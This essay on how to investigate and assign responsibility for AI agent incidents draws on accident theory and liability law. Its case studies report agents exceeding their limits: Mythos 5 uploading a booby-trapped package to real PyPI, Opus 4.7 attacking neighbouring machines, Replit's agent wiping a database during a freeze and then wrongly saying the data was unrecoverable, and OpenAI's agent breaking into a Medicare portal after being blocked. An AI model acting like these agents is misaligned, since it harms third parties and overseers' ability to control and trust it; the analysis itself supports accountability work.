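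Even if all evidence is a matter of probability, some of it can be sensitive to the fact in dispute. An eyewitness may be right only 80% of the time, and courts convict people on DNA matches whose strength is a statistic. But if someone else had climbed the fence, the witness would probably have given a different account, and that person would almost certainly have left different DNA.

The internal research model's case shows how relying on a recurrence rate can lead to a wrong finding about a real incident. Suppose the log had ended just after the model read the company's name, and an investigator had to decide whether the model kept attacking. In 94.5% of re-runs it continued for at least ten more actions, which is far above the civil standard of proof. An investigator who relied on that rate would have wrongly concluded that the model kept attacking, when in the actual incident it stopped.

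A rate across many runs also can't establish what a model believed in one of them. In Anthropic's simulated exercise, Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as fake in 76% of the harmful runs. If someone deleted the reasoning from one of those transcripts, the 76% would be a fair basis for guessing that the model had taken the environment for a simulation, but not for a finding that it had.

Resampling partly solves this problem. The rodeo figures concern 999 other people, whereas a re-run starts with the same model and the same transcript as the incident. Editing the transcript also gives something close to the causal connection that Thomson wanted. Opus 4.7 never attacked in the re-runs that included the operator's note prohibiting access, so an investigator can say that, at that point in the transcript, attacking depended on the absence of such a note.

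But the re-runs can't show what happened in the original incident after the point where they branch off. The 5.5% would have been the same if the internal model had carried on, so by Enoch and colleagues' test it is insensitive to whether the model stopped. Only the original log can show that. For Opus 4.7, explaining why one particular run went ahead requires both the re-runs and what the model wrote at the time.

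None of this prevents a company from acting on rates alone. It can withdraw a model that causes severe harm in 82% of tests without proving anything about any one run, just as the rodeo can build a higher fence without accusing anybody. In a report, the rate and the finding should have separate entries. For the internal model, they might be: *Stopped within ten actions in 5.5% of re-runs from action 1,238. In the incident itself, stopped.*

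## Tracing causes and deciding who answers for the harm

The security vendor whose database Mythos 5 entered had no part in the exercise. Its managers might learn from re-runs how likely the model was to do this, but they will also want to know why it happened and who should answer for it. Accident investigators have argued over similar questions for about a century, and most no longer look for the cause in the last person to touch the controls.

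### From operator error to system control

In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), the American insurance engineer Herbert Heinrich attributed 88% of industrial accidents to unsafe acts by workers. He pictured the events leading to an accident as a row of falling dominoes, with the unsafe act just before the accident. An investigator who found that act had an easy remedy, which was to correct or replace the worker.

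In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow criticized the habit of blaming operators for accidents. One of his main examples was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, where a control panel light suggested that a valve had closed. The light showed only that the plant had sent the signal to close it, and the valve was stuck open. Perrow argued that small failures in complex systems can combine in ways nobody anticipates, and that tightly coupled systems leave operators no time to recover. He concluded that a system that is both complex and tightly coupled will have accidents however careful its operators are.

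In *Human Error* (1990), the psychologist James Reason distinguished active failures, such as a pilot's slip, from latent ones, such as a poor design, which may lie dormant for years. He later pictured an organisation's defences as slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up.

Some accidents involve no failed part. NASA's Mars Polar Lander probably crashed in 1999 because its legs jolted as they unfolded, producing a signal that the software interpreted as touchdown, which shut off the engines in mid-air. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson therefore treats safety as a problem of control. Managers, operators and software each constrain the level below them, and each relies on a model of what that level is doing. Accidents tend to happen when the model no longer matches the facts and no feedback corrects it.

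Leveson's account fits the PyPI upload best. Anthropic thought the exercise was sealed off from the internet, and the agent got this belief from its prompt. No live monitor alerted Anthropic to the error. Only the agent saw evidence against the belief, and it explained that evidence away. Perrow's account fits less well, because an open internet connection is a simple fault that testing could have found. Tight coupling did matter later, because 15 outside systems installed the package in under an hour.

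### What a just culture does with blame

In *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997), Reason argued that individuals can deserve blame even if every accident has causes in the wider system. He wanted a "just culture", in which staff can report honest mistakes without punishment but know that recklessness and sabotage will be punished. In a widely used version by the engineer and lawyer David Marx, managers console someone who made a slip, coach someone who drifted into a risky habit, and discipline someone who consciously disregarded a serious risk. Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher and pilot, objected that people will always dispute where these lines fall, so who draws them matters more.

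The leniency exists mainly to keep people reporting, which is a reason to extend it to Anthropic's engineers but not to a model. However, Reason's substitution test works for both. Investigators ask whether somebody else with similar training would have done the same thing in the same situation. If so, the situation is probably at fault.

Anthropic in effect ran this test when it gave the incident transcripts to other models. They usually declined to take the step that Mythos 5 took, so the situation can't fully explain what Mythos 5 did. But some models acted against the neighbouring machines as readily as the internal research model had. This suggests that the situation in that incident leads several models to act the same way, and that fixing it matters more than finding fault with one of them.

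### A framework for agent incidents

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, adapted this tradition to AI agents. They borrowed the idea of a chain of causes from methods such as the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, which aviation investigators use to trace an unsafe act back through its preconditions and supervision to the organisation. Their own framework sorts causes into three groups:

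- system factors, which stay the same from one use to the next: training data and feedback, learning methods, the developer's standing instructions, and the scaffolding (roughly, the harness);
- contextual factors, which vary with the task: how somebody defined it, which tools the agent had, and what information it met;
- cognitive errors, which are observable failures to notice something, understand it, choose well or carry out the choice.

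Cognitive errors are the causes closest to the harm, and they arise from the system and its context. Ezell and colleagues use the term to generate hypotheses, without assuming that the system has a human-like mind. If a factor fits two groups, they advise choosing the one that helps find a fix.

The framework was applied to EchoLeak, a flaw in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot. Researchers had shown that hidden instructions in an email could make Copilot reveal confidential data. Public information wasn't enough to tell which cognitive error Copilot had made. It might have mistaken the instructions for its user's, or it might have recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. These errors need different fixes.

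Ezell and colleagues want every incident report to include the exact model and system version, the settings needed to reproduce the run, a list of the tools and what they could access, and at least a redacted log. They also want developers to keep fuller records for investigators: the inputs and outputs of every component, a change log for each new model version, and the state of each tool before, during and after use. They suggest a default retention period that firms extend for riskier uses. In 2025 Anthropic kept customers' data for 30 days by default. If it had applied the same limit to its own test transcripts, it could not have found the January incident in August.

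Thorough records can also help a firm's opponents in a lawsuit, and Ezell and colleagues warn that legal uncertainty discourages firms from keeping them. Congress has reduced this problem in aviation by barring the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports from evidence in damages cases. AI companies have no equivalent protection.

### Causes of the PyPI upload

The table applies the framework to the Mythos 5 run, using evidence from Anthropic.

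| Factor | What happened | Evidence that it contributed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System: training | Anthropic left out some alignment environments | Suggestive |
| System: scaffolding | The run's history was condensed into a summary twice | The model's answers about real-world harm changed afterwards |
| Context: tools | Credentials in the exercise opened a route to the real internet | Very strong: without it there could be no upload |
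| Context: information | The prompt stated that there was no internet access | Probable, but nobody has tested it separately |
| Context: task | The prompt set no scope | A reminder of scope stopped most re-runs if it came last |
| Cognitive: understanding | The model took real systems for simulated ones | Clear that it happened, less clear that it changed the decision |
| Cognitive: decision | It went ahead despite a harm it had named | Other models usually declined |

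Execution is missing because the model carried out its plan competently. An investigator who looks only for malfunctions would miss this kind of failure.

The summaries deserve more attention. Researchers interrupted the session to ask questions, and the share of answers that acknowledged possible real-world harm fell to almost zero after the first summary, at about action 870, and stayed there through the upload. It rose to around 40% after the second summary, at about action 1,690. Perhaps the first summary recorded the simulation as an established fact and the second didn't. Anthropic notes these changes but doesn't explain them. The text of the summaries might help explain them, which is a good reason to keep logs from every component.

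The internal research model and the early Opus 4.6 both ended up with unsolvable tasks, but the booby-trapped package may have been the intended solution to the Mythos 5 exercise. A report on that exercise should therefore not list an unsolvable task among the causes, and should record only that the task may have been impossible.

Reason's Swiss cheese model also leads investigators to look for missing defences. Anthropic checked what some of its existing safeguards would have done. The filters that stop customers from using Claude for hacking would have ended the session almost immediately, but they are unsuitable for hacking exercises because they would end any such exercise. The classifier that blocks dangerous actions in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal research model's, possibly because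 that run looked so much like an ordinary exercise.

### The training that Anthropic left out

Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. Training for the first included early forms of a few "alignment environments", exercises designed to teach a model appropriate limits. In one type, something legitimately blocks the task, and the model earns a reward only if it accepts failure instead of trying to get round the block. Training for the second version left these environments out and also penalised unnecessary clarifying questions.

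Anthropic left the environments out because it had weak evidence that they made the model lazy and little evidence that they helped. The second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the gap was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found it much more usable, so Anthropic released it. The company now calls the removal a mistake based on imperfect information and thinks it probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment.

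In a later experiment, Anthropic resumed training from a midway checkpoint with more alignment environments. On a scale from 1 (best) to 10, the resulting model averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. So this kind of training seems to reduce biased reasoning.

It is harder to show that the missing environments caused the upload. Older models, from Sonnet 4 to Opus 4.8, averaged between about 4.5 and 5.9 on the same scale, which is worse than Mythos 5. Anthropic also put three of them (Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8) through its simulated hacking exercise, where they did something severely harmful in 21% to 39% of runs, compared with 82% for Mythos 5. The two tests used different scenarios, but biased reasoning evidently isn't the whole explanation. The penalty for asking questions also changed at the same time, which makes the cause harder to isolate.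 The most direct test would be to run the first version of Mythos 5 from the point where the released version chose its plan, but Anthropic doesn't report doing this.

Another possible cause is a set of faulty training tasks on mock websites, some of which had no working solution. In these tasks, Mythos 5 sometimes guessed passwords or invented card details and justified this by saying, correctly, that the site was simulated. This behavior seems to resemble the PyPI incident, but by the end of training it was rarer in Mythos 5 (0.14% of such tasks) than in Opus 5 (0.21%), which behaved much better in the later tests.

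The framework has no natural place for the decision to release the more usable version. A log of changes would record that somebody removed the environments, but not that staff preferred the result or that the tests were too imprecise to be conclusive. The aviation system that Ezell and colleagues drew on has a separate level for organisational influences, and a report on an agent should restore it. Otherwise the report would trace the harm back to "training" and leave out the decisions people made about that training.

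### The responsibility gap

We normally hold someone responsible for what a machine does only if they understand its behaviour well enough and can control it. In "The responsibility gap" (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that neither the maker nor the operator of a machine that learns can predict what it will do in a new situation. He thought we must either give up such machines or accept that sometimes nobody is responsible.

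The most convincing reply is that people can be responsible for releasing something they know to be unpredictable. Jack Nelson, deputy general counsel of the software company Ivanti, made this point in the Los Angeles Times article *AI agents are hacking companies. Who’s legally responsible?* by comparing the developers, with some hesitation, to a tiger owner who leaves the cage unlocked. The owner can be responsible without foreseeing whom the tiger will bite, and Anthropic can likewise be responsible without having foreseen the PyPI upload. It knew that a model with instructions to hack and no safeguards might attack a stranger if it got online, which is presumably why the exercise was supposed to be offline.

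Sven Nyholm (2018) argued that people and machines usually act together, with the person in charge and answerable, much as a manager is for a team. His argument is less persuasive for a run of up to 34 hours that nobody was watching. Daniel Tigard (2021) denied that there is a responsibility gap, because holding someone responsible also includes demanding explanations and changes, and these demands make sense even without a culprit. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci (2021) thought there were several gaps, including one in culpability and one in public accountability, and that they need different remedies.

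In the Claude incidents, the culpability gap is fairly real, but the other gaps are mostly avoidable. No individual seems to have behaved badly enough to deserve much blame for what happened to the vendor. Anthropic can still explain itself, compensate people and change its training, whether or not anyone there was culpable. The misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular over internet access left it unclear who should have checked, but this is a common problem with contractors and has little to do with machine learning.

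Responsibility is harder to assign when a court can't find anyone behind the agent. Shruti Rajagopalan, in a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), notes that corporations, Hindu idols and rivers have had legal personality, but always with human officeholders who could be questioned, prosecuted and replaced. An AI agent can act without any such person. She concludes that making the agent a legal person wouldn't help, because there would still be nobody to enforce the law against.

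### Risky agents without intentions

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) worry that companies could escape liability by replacing people with software, because much of the law depends on intent and they believe that current AI systems have none. They propose two approaches that courts already use. A court can presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, or it can ignore intentions and ask whether the people who designed, trained and deployed the program took reasonable care.

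Ayres and Balkin also explain why the law ever asks about a person's actual state of mind. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court required proof that a man prosecuted for online threats had some awareness of how threatening his messages were, because a stricter rule might frighten people out of lawful speech. A program has no liberty to protect and cannot be frightened into silence, so they see no reason to apply a subjective test to it. Nobody should get a lower duty of care by using an AI agent instead of a human one.

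This argument is persuasive for compensation but less so for punishment. Unlike the program, the engineer or company on trial has liberty at stake, and Ayres and Balkin would judge them too by reasonableness instead of recklessness, knowledge and purpose. In a criminal case, that could mean convicting someone for carelessness where the offence requires intent.

An incident report shouldn't use the legal presumption that foreseeable results are intended. If Mythos 5's package foreseeably reached outsiders, a court could treat the model as having intended that, which would make the vendor's case easier. But the same presumption in an incident report would mislead readers trying to predict the model's behaviour, because there is no evidence that it was targeting outsiders.

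### Duties for the agent itself

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Law-Following AI* that the law should impose duties directly on AI agents. They would make an agent a "legal actor", meaning that the law would attribute actions to it and judge them against its duties, but it would not need to be a legal person with rights. They compare an agent to a knife that could tell when someone was about to commit murder with it and could retract its blade. It would be reasonable to require such a knife to do so.

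They answer the objection that software has no mental states by arguing that courts already infer people's intentions from outward evidence. A court could treat an agent as knowing whatever somebody had put into its context, or rely on its chain of thought as evidence. Lawmakers could also write parallel offences that apply to agents and require only the harmful conduct. The rule about context would give strange results in the Claude incidents, because the context contained both the prompt's false statement about the internet and the evidence against it.

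O'Keefe and colleagues deny that giving agents legal duties would let companies escape responsibility. Under their proposal, developers would have to design agents that obey the law, at least for high-stakes uses. O'Keefe and colleagues think these duties would be most valuable in government, where officials often have immunity and lawsuits are a weak threat. In practice the two proposals overlap a good deal, since both put the burden on companies. Ayres and Balkin want courts to ask mostly whether the company took care, while O'Keefe and colleagues want them to also ask whether the agent broke the law.

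The second question is useful to an investigator, but a duty to obey the law would probably not have prevented the PyPI upload. Mythos 5 had already rejected a real upload in its reasoning, but then misjudged whether the registry was real, or talked itself out of believing that it was. An agent committed to obeying the law could still break it in this way.

Some scholars would go beyond design and punish agents. According to *How to Count AIs* (2026), a competent agent would refrain from harm if the law responded with a sanction that set back its goals. But the sanction has to fall on the agent that did wrong, and that agent is hard to identify. The session that uploaded the package timed out, and the same model runs in many other sessions that did nothing of the kind. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) raises a different concern, that billions of agents could each obey laws written for people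 and still cause harm together through fast decisions that are individually harmless.

In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) take a middle position, in which courts could treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for particular legal purposes, depending on a list of factors, without making the system a person. The law firm Jones Walker summarises their approach as separating an entity's status from the question of who its conduct is attributed to, which may be a developer, an integrator or a user. This seems the most workable of the proposals, because a court could accept that Opus 4.7 broke into a system on purpose and still hold Anthropic liable.

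### Negligence and product liability

Victims can already sue under existing law without any of these proposals. Keith (2026), in *Panel*, reports from a discussion of AI agents at the Congressional Internet Caucus on 13 October that a negligence claim needs a duty of care, a failure to take reasonable precautions, a recognised injury and a causal link. For the Claude incidents, the natural claim is that nobody checked whether the exercise was offline, and a court could decide that without determining what the model believed.

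A claim based on the model's behaviour would be harder to win because it would depend on what Anthropic could have foreseen. It would help the victim that Anthropic had already published examples of reckless behaviour by an earlier model, Mythos Preview, which had searched for users' credentials through low-level system access. The company's admission that it was wrong to drop the alignment environments might also help, although a mistaken decision is not necessarily careless.

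Since 1 January 2026, *California Civil Code section 1714.46*, created by the bill AB 316, has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system "autonomously caused the harm". The California Senate Rules Committee acknowledged in *AB 316* (2025) that no defendant was known to have succeeded with such a defence. Air Canada had tried a similar one in British Columbia after its chatbot promised a passenger a discount that he couldn't have. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but a tribunal ordered the airline to pay him $812.02.

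The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition narrow. Defendants may still dispute causation and foreseeability, and may argue that someone else was partly at fault. The California Chamber of Commerce and the trade group TechNet had feared that the bill would exclude such evidence, but late amendments clarified that it doesn't. So a company can't defend itself by blaming the AI, but it can blame a contractor or say that nobody could have foreseen what the AI did, which is close to Matthias's argument.

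Product liability doesn't depend on carelessness. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) explains that under the revised EU directive, a claimant must prove a defect, damage and a link between them. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect, and the test now takes account of a product's ability to keep learning. The directive treats software, including cloud services, as a product, and the providers of AI systems as manufacturers. Companies have another reason to keep good logs, because courts can order them to disclose evidence and may presume a defect if they refuse, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026).

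Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. In June, only Hungary had done so and ten other states had published drafts, according to Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*. Ireland had not published a draft by 4 December, though its government had said it would meet the deadline, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). The European Commission withdrew a separate proposed directive on AI liability in 2025, according to Ganado Advocates' *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (2026). In Britain, the Law Commission is consulting until 14 January 2027 on a similar change to product liability.

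The directive wouldn't have helped most of the victims of the Claude incidents, even if it had been in force. Only natural persons can claim, which excludes the security vendor. The directive covers the destruction or corruption of data that isn't used professionally, such as a customer's family photographs. The user whose account Opus 4.7 deleted might therefore qualify, but those whose data the model only read probably wouldn't. The directive also applies only to products that a company puts on the market or into service after 9 December, and these incidents happened in tests of a kind that Anthropic runs before release.

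Matthias's argument could apply here too. A manufacturer can generally defend itself by showing that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although the directive lets states restrict this defence in some cases. Anthropic says that reliably finding every failure before release is an unsolved problem. A court would have to decide whether the defect was undiscoverable or Anthropic just hadn't tested for it.

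### Why criminal intent is hard to show

The main American hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who knowingly or intentionally access a computer without authorisation. Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, told the Associated Press that nothing suggests the companies directed their agents into anyone else's network. He thought that even if an agent acted intentionally, its intention would be hard to attribute to its maker.

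The law normally attributes criminal intent to a company through its employees. An AI agent isn't an employee, and *Governing AI Agents* (2025) describes an apparent consensus that it can't be an agent in the common-law sense either. A court can convict someone who uses an innocent party to commit a crime, such as an adult who sends a child to steal, but the adult must have intended the theft.

Prosecuting recklessness looks more promising. Michael Zweiback, a former federal cybercrime prosecutor, said that the Justice Department has statutes it could use against a company that tests its agents recklessly. The hacking statute includes an offence of recklessly causing damage, but it still requires somebody to have accessed the computer intentionally. Prosecutors would have to find that person or persuade a court that the agent's access meets that requirement.

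### The American debate in September and October 2026

Officials in Washington mostly treated the incidents as a question about the companies. At a congressional hearing in September, Senator Josh Hawley, who had opened his own investigation, questioned the FBI's director, Kash Patel. Patel called autonomous attacks "the new frontier" but said the bureau should pursue people who build models to commit crimes. No laboratory in the summer's incidents fits that description. The attorney general, Todd Blanche, said his department would not regulate AI but would investigate anyone in the field who broke criminal law.

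Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told lawmakers that AI laboratories were asking for an exemption from liability and that he opposed it. President Trump resisted calls for more oversight, though he announced plans for an AI "czar" and a task force. Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei urged the industry to slow down.

The October panel focused more on civil law. Aaron Rieke, a former Federal Trade Commission official, argued that the commission's ban on unfair or deceptive practices could apply to companies that use AI. "The lawyers aren't coming for the model; they're coming for your company," Keith quotes him saying. Participants warned against assuming that a developer had criminal intent because its agent did something unlawful. They also saw difficulties where several parties had modified an open model, since each could blame the others.

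The panel discussed compulsory insurance on the model of the Price-Anderson Act, which has governed liability for nuclear accidents in the United States since 1957. Insurers would struggle to price the risk, because the technology changes quickly and different companies' systems may share the same weakness. The Act requires nuclear operators to carry insurance but caps what they have to pay, and Bessent might not like the cap.

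### "Rogue" agents and configuration errors

People make two opposite complaints about how companies describe these incidents. Bernard Montel of the security firm Tenable makes one of them in TechRadar's *Calling an AI agent “rogue” is a dangerous way of deflecting blame*. He argues that the word makes an engineering failure sound like an unpredictable rebellion and gives the maker a scapegoat. In his view, models have no agency and almost always do what somebody optimised them to do, but in a way the developers didn't expect. He thinks developers should answer for the model's basic safety, and the businesses that deploy it for the permissions they grant.

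Montel is right about the word "rogue". It suggests that the agent had abandoned its task, but all the Claude models were still trying to win the exercises they had been given. It also doesn't indicate who left the connection open. Tenable sells security products, so it benefits from the view that better controls are the remedy, but that doesn't make the view wrong.

Comparisons between models support the opposite complaint, that "configuration error" hides a defect in the model. In Anthropic's simulated hacking exercise, Sonnet 5 did something severely harmful in only 12% of runs, although it faced the same kind of impossible task as Mythos 5. Mythos 5 tried to break out of its environment in about 60% of runs in other tests, while Mythos 5.1 never tried to in the same tests. A fault in the test environment can't explain these differences. A company that read only about the misconfiguration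 might check its network and keep using the worse model.

These complaints are compatible, because a defect in a model is also the result of what someone did. Anthropic suspects that some models break out more often mainly because flawed training environments rewarded them for cheating. If so, Mythos 5 was doing what its training had encouraged, as Montel would say, and was defective for that reason. Montel would shift liability to the vendor when a defect makes a model behave differently from what the vendor promised, so he needs investigators to look for such defects.

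"Configuration error" can be a more convenient excuse for a developer than a defect in the model, because it puts the blame on whoever set up the environment, who may be a contractor or a customer. If an agent wipes a customer's database, for example, its developer has an obvious interest in finding that the customer's permissions were too broad. Anthropic didn't use the phrase to shift blame in July, because it accepted responsibility for the fixes.

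An investigator can guard against both excuses, "the agent went rogue" and "the environment was misconfigured", by asking who could have changed each cause. Somebody at Anthropic or Irregular could have tested the connection. Anthropic could have watched the run, kept the alignment environments or tested the model on an impossible task before release. The first excuse leaves out everyone who could have done these things, and the second leaves out everyone except those who could have tested the connection.

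## Writing the report on an agent in ordinary use

Anthropic could investigate its incidents closely because it had trained the models, kept the transcripts and commissioned the tests. Most people who have to report on an agent have much less information and access. They may be customers whose database has disappeared, or officials who learn from an email that someone else's agent has accessed their server.

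### What an outside investigator lacks

When a company uses a coding agent, several firms usually hold parts of the record. The customer has the conversation, the platform has the tool calls, and the hosting company has the database log. The company that trained the model may have the full chain of thought, if anyone kept it, since many products show users only a summary. Each firm deletes data on its own schedule, and each would prefer that another firm be at fault.

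Occasionally a bystander has the best record of what an agent did. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts on a long-dormant German wiki and rebuilt the deleted pages from its edit history. OpenAI then acknowledged that its agents had been writing to outside websites and that it hadn't disclosed this. The edit history shows what the agents posted, but not what anyone had asked them to do or how they reasoned beforehand.

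An outsider also can't do the re-runs that revealed so much about the Claude incidents, because they require the same model version, the developer's standing instructions and every result the tools returned. A customer can type the original request again, but by then the developer may have updated the model, and the conditions that led to the deletion may be gone.

Users' instructions also tend to be vaguer than "find the flag", and users sometimes benefit from the vagueness. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, paid people according to the die roll they reported. About 95% were honest when they reported the roll themselves, but only 12% to 16% were honest when they could delegate the report to a machine by choosing a goal between accuracy and profit, without having to tell it to cheat. A reporter should therefore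 quote the user's instruction word for word, because readers can't tell from a summary such as "asked the agent to improve results" how much the user left open.

Exposure is also harder to establish. A laboratory can count its test runs, but a customer whose agent deleted a database doesn't know how many other customers gave the same agent the same access without losing anything.

### Replit's agent and its confession

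In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software founders, was building an application with an agent from Replit, a platform where people build software by describing what they want. He had declared a freeze, so the agent was not supposed to change anything without his permission. On the ninth day it ran a command that wiped the live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. When Lemkin demanded an explanation, the agent wrote that it had seen empty query results, "panicked instead of thinking" and violated explicit instructions. It also told him that he couldn't restore the data, but he tried anyway and succeeded.

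Lemkin described the deletion as an act, and so did the agent, whose account included a motive, a broken rule and an admission. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, also wrote that the agent had deleted the data, but he added that this should never have been possible. The fixes he announced fit an event reading. Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones, make restoring data easier, and add a mode in which the agent could plan and chat without changing anything.

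The evidence for a breach is good, because Lemkin posted screenshots of the exchange, including the agent's acknowledgement of the freeze. There is no independent evidence that the agent panicked. Lemkin's angry questions invited a confession, and the human writing used to train the model includes plenty of engineers apologising for deleting things. The agent's claim that he couldn't restore the data was easy to check and turned out to be false, which is a reason to be careful with the claims that nobody can check. The confession is still useful as a lead, because Replit's logs should show whether the agent's queries returned empty results just before the deletion, as it claimed.

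The event reading also has strong support. An agent working on development could write to the live database, and the freeze existed only as text in the agent's instructions. Lemkin complained that the platform gave him no way to enforce a freeze, and said that the agent broke the freeze again shortly afterwards. Panic doesn't explain a second breach very well. A simpler explanation is that the model didn't reliably follow a written instruction and nothing else prevented the breach.

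### Kiro and "user error"

The *Financial Times* first reported the deletion by Amazon's Kiro agent in February 2026, citing Amazon employees. They described the deletion as an act by the agent, saying that engineers had let Kiro resolve a problem and it decided to delete and recreate the environment. One senior employee said the resulting outage and a second one were small but "entirely foreseeable". Amazon denied that the second outage had affected its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS).

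Amazon's account of the December outage is unusual because it treats the harm as a person's act. Amazon blamed user error and called the involvement of its AI tool, Kiro, a coincidence, since the same thing could happen with any developer tool or through manual action. It said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before acting, but that the engineer had broader permissions than expected. It also stressed that the disruption affected only one service, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one region in mainland China.

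Amazon's comparison with "any developer tool" overlooks an important difference in who chose the deletion. An ordinary script deletes an environment only if somebody has written the deletion into it, whereas the employees' account suggests that Kiro was the first to choose deletion. But deleting and rebuilding an environment is a common repair in cloud computing, and a competent engineer might have chosen it too. Kiro's mistake may have been not checking what depended on the environment. An investigator would need the engineer's request, the alternatives Kiro considered and any checks it made. Amazon has published none of these, so outsiders can't say whether Kiro chose badly or chose reasonably based on bad information.

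Amazon responded by requiring a second person to review access to live systems. This would make sense if permissions were at fault, but also if Amazon thought its agent might propose something foolish. The *Financial Times* also reported that Amazon wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week. That target belongs in a report as a management decision, although nobody has shown that it contributed to the outage.

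### The Medicare portal

The Australian case was strictly a test, since it happened during an internal evaluation at OpenAI, but the task was ordinary web research and the agency whose server the agent entered knew nothing about the evaluation. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) summarises the company's account. An experimental model was looking for government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities, and had trouble finding the figures. It then got into parts of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service that were closed to the public, where it ran commands and created files. It also obtained credentials, aggregate statistics and some of the service's internal files. OpenAI found no access to individual records.

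Ministers described the incident as a deliberate act. In Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese says that the agent was repeatedly blocked but "didn't accept 'no' for an answer". His deputy, Richard Marles, said it had chosen to "scale the fence". In a later press release, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), the government called it a rogue agent that had "infiltrated" government websites.

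OpenAI preferred to treat the incident as an event rather than a deliberate act. Its strategy chief, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that agents can be used "in an accidental way, which is what happened here", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). A spokesperson had said earlier that "our models took actions we did not intend". The only intention mentioned there is the company's, and OpenAI might not have intended the break-in even if the model had aimed at it.

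The strongest challenge to the ministers came from a news report, *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* (Martin, 2026), which examined archived copies of the portal's code. Since March 2025, that code had directed anyone who queried the statistics to an address that needed no login, so the agent may have gone where the site sent it. The internal file names that Albanese mentioned might have come from the same public code, and the files the agent wrote might have been chart images, which the portal had been generating for years. A former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told Martin it was unclear whether this was a hack in the normal sense.

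Later evidence makes this innocent explanation less likely. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) quotes the email that OpenAI sent on 10 September to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. OpenAI wrote that the model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting interface, and had created and read back a small test file. Making a test file is part of checking whether a server will run commands, not part of drawing a chart. Services Australia also confirmed a vulnerability on 15 September. The commands are therefore much stronger evidence of a break-in than the missing login, which is only weak evidence.

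OpenAI's own accounts conflict on whether the model accessed credentials. In the email, OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence of such access, but its public account later in September listed credentials among the things the model retrieved. Neither OpenAI nor the government has released the agent's logs, so outsiders can't check what the blocks were, how often they appeared, or how the model interpreted them.

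### Whom readers blame

These descriptions matter because readers use them to assign blame. In *How Humans Judge Machines*, Hidalgo and colleagues (2021) showed nearly 6,000 Americans more than 80 scenarios involving harm or risk. Some participants read about a person and others about a machine doing the same thing, and they rated features such as harm, intention and moral wrongness. Participants judged people more by their intentions and machines more by outcomes. In one scenario, a politician or an algorithm could save half a town from a tsunami with certainty, but tries to save everyone and fails. Participants were more forgiving of the politician.

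Readers may still think of a machine as having a mind. In *Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021), Michael Stuart and Markus Kneer gave 513 people a story in which a person, a company or a robot knowingly ran a risk of serious harm. Participants attributed similar knowledge to all three and judged them about equally blameworthy. Stuart and Kneer suspected that people might mean only that the robot "knew" in a metaphorical sense, but when they offered that option, participants mostly didn't choose it. This suggests that reporters can't rely on quotation marks around "knew" to cancel the word's usual meaning.

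Stuart and Kneer's robot also received less blame when the harm happened than when it didn't. This doesn't necessarily contradict Hidalgo's finding about outcomes, because Hidalgo and colleagues compared the wrongness of actions across many scenarios, while Stuart and Kneer varied the outcome of a single story and asked how much blame the agent deserved. Stuart and Kneer suggest that people hold back from blaming a robot for real harm because they sense that doing so might let a responsible human escape blame. A report should describe the harm separately from the behaviour, since the size of the harm can affect how readers judge the same action. Albanese called the direct implications of the Medicare breach minor, which is true of the data but doesn't show that the agent behaved acceptably.

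Blaming a machine can reduce the blame placed on people. In another experiment, *Playing the Blame Game with Robots* (2021), Kneer and Stuart told 347 people about an AI system that risked poisoning people with a new fertiliser, and varied how capable the system was. Participants were more willing to call a more sophisticated system reckless, and the blame seemed to shift from its user to the system. A report that dwells on an agent's ingenuity might have the same effect.

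Minjoo Joo's *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (2024) suggests that the layout of a report matters too. Participants who thought an AI had a humanlike mind blamed it more. They also blamed the company less, but only when they had to divide blame among everyone involved instead of rating each party separately. A form with a "percentage of fault" field may therefore create a trade-off that separate entries would avoid.

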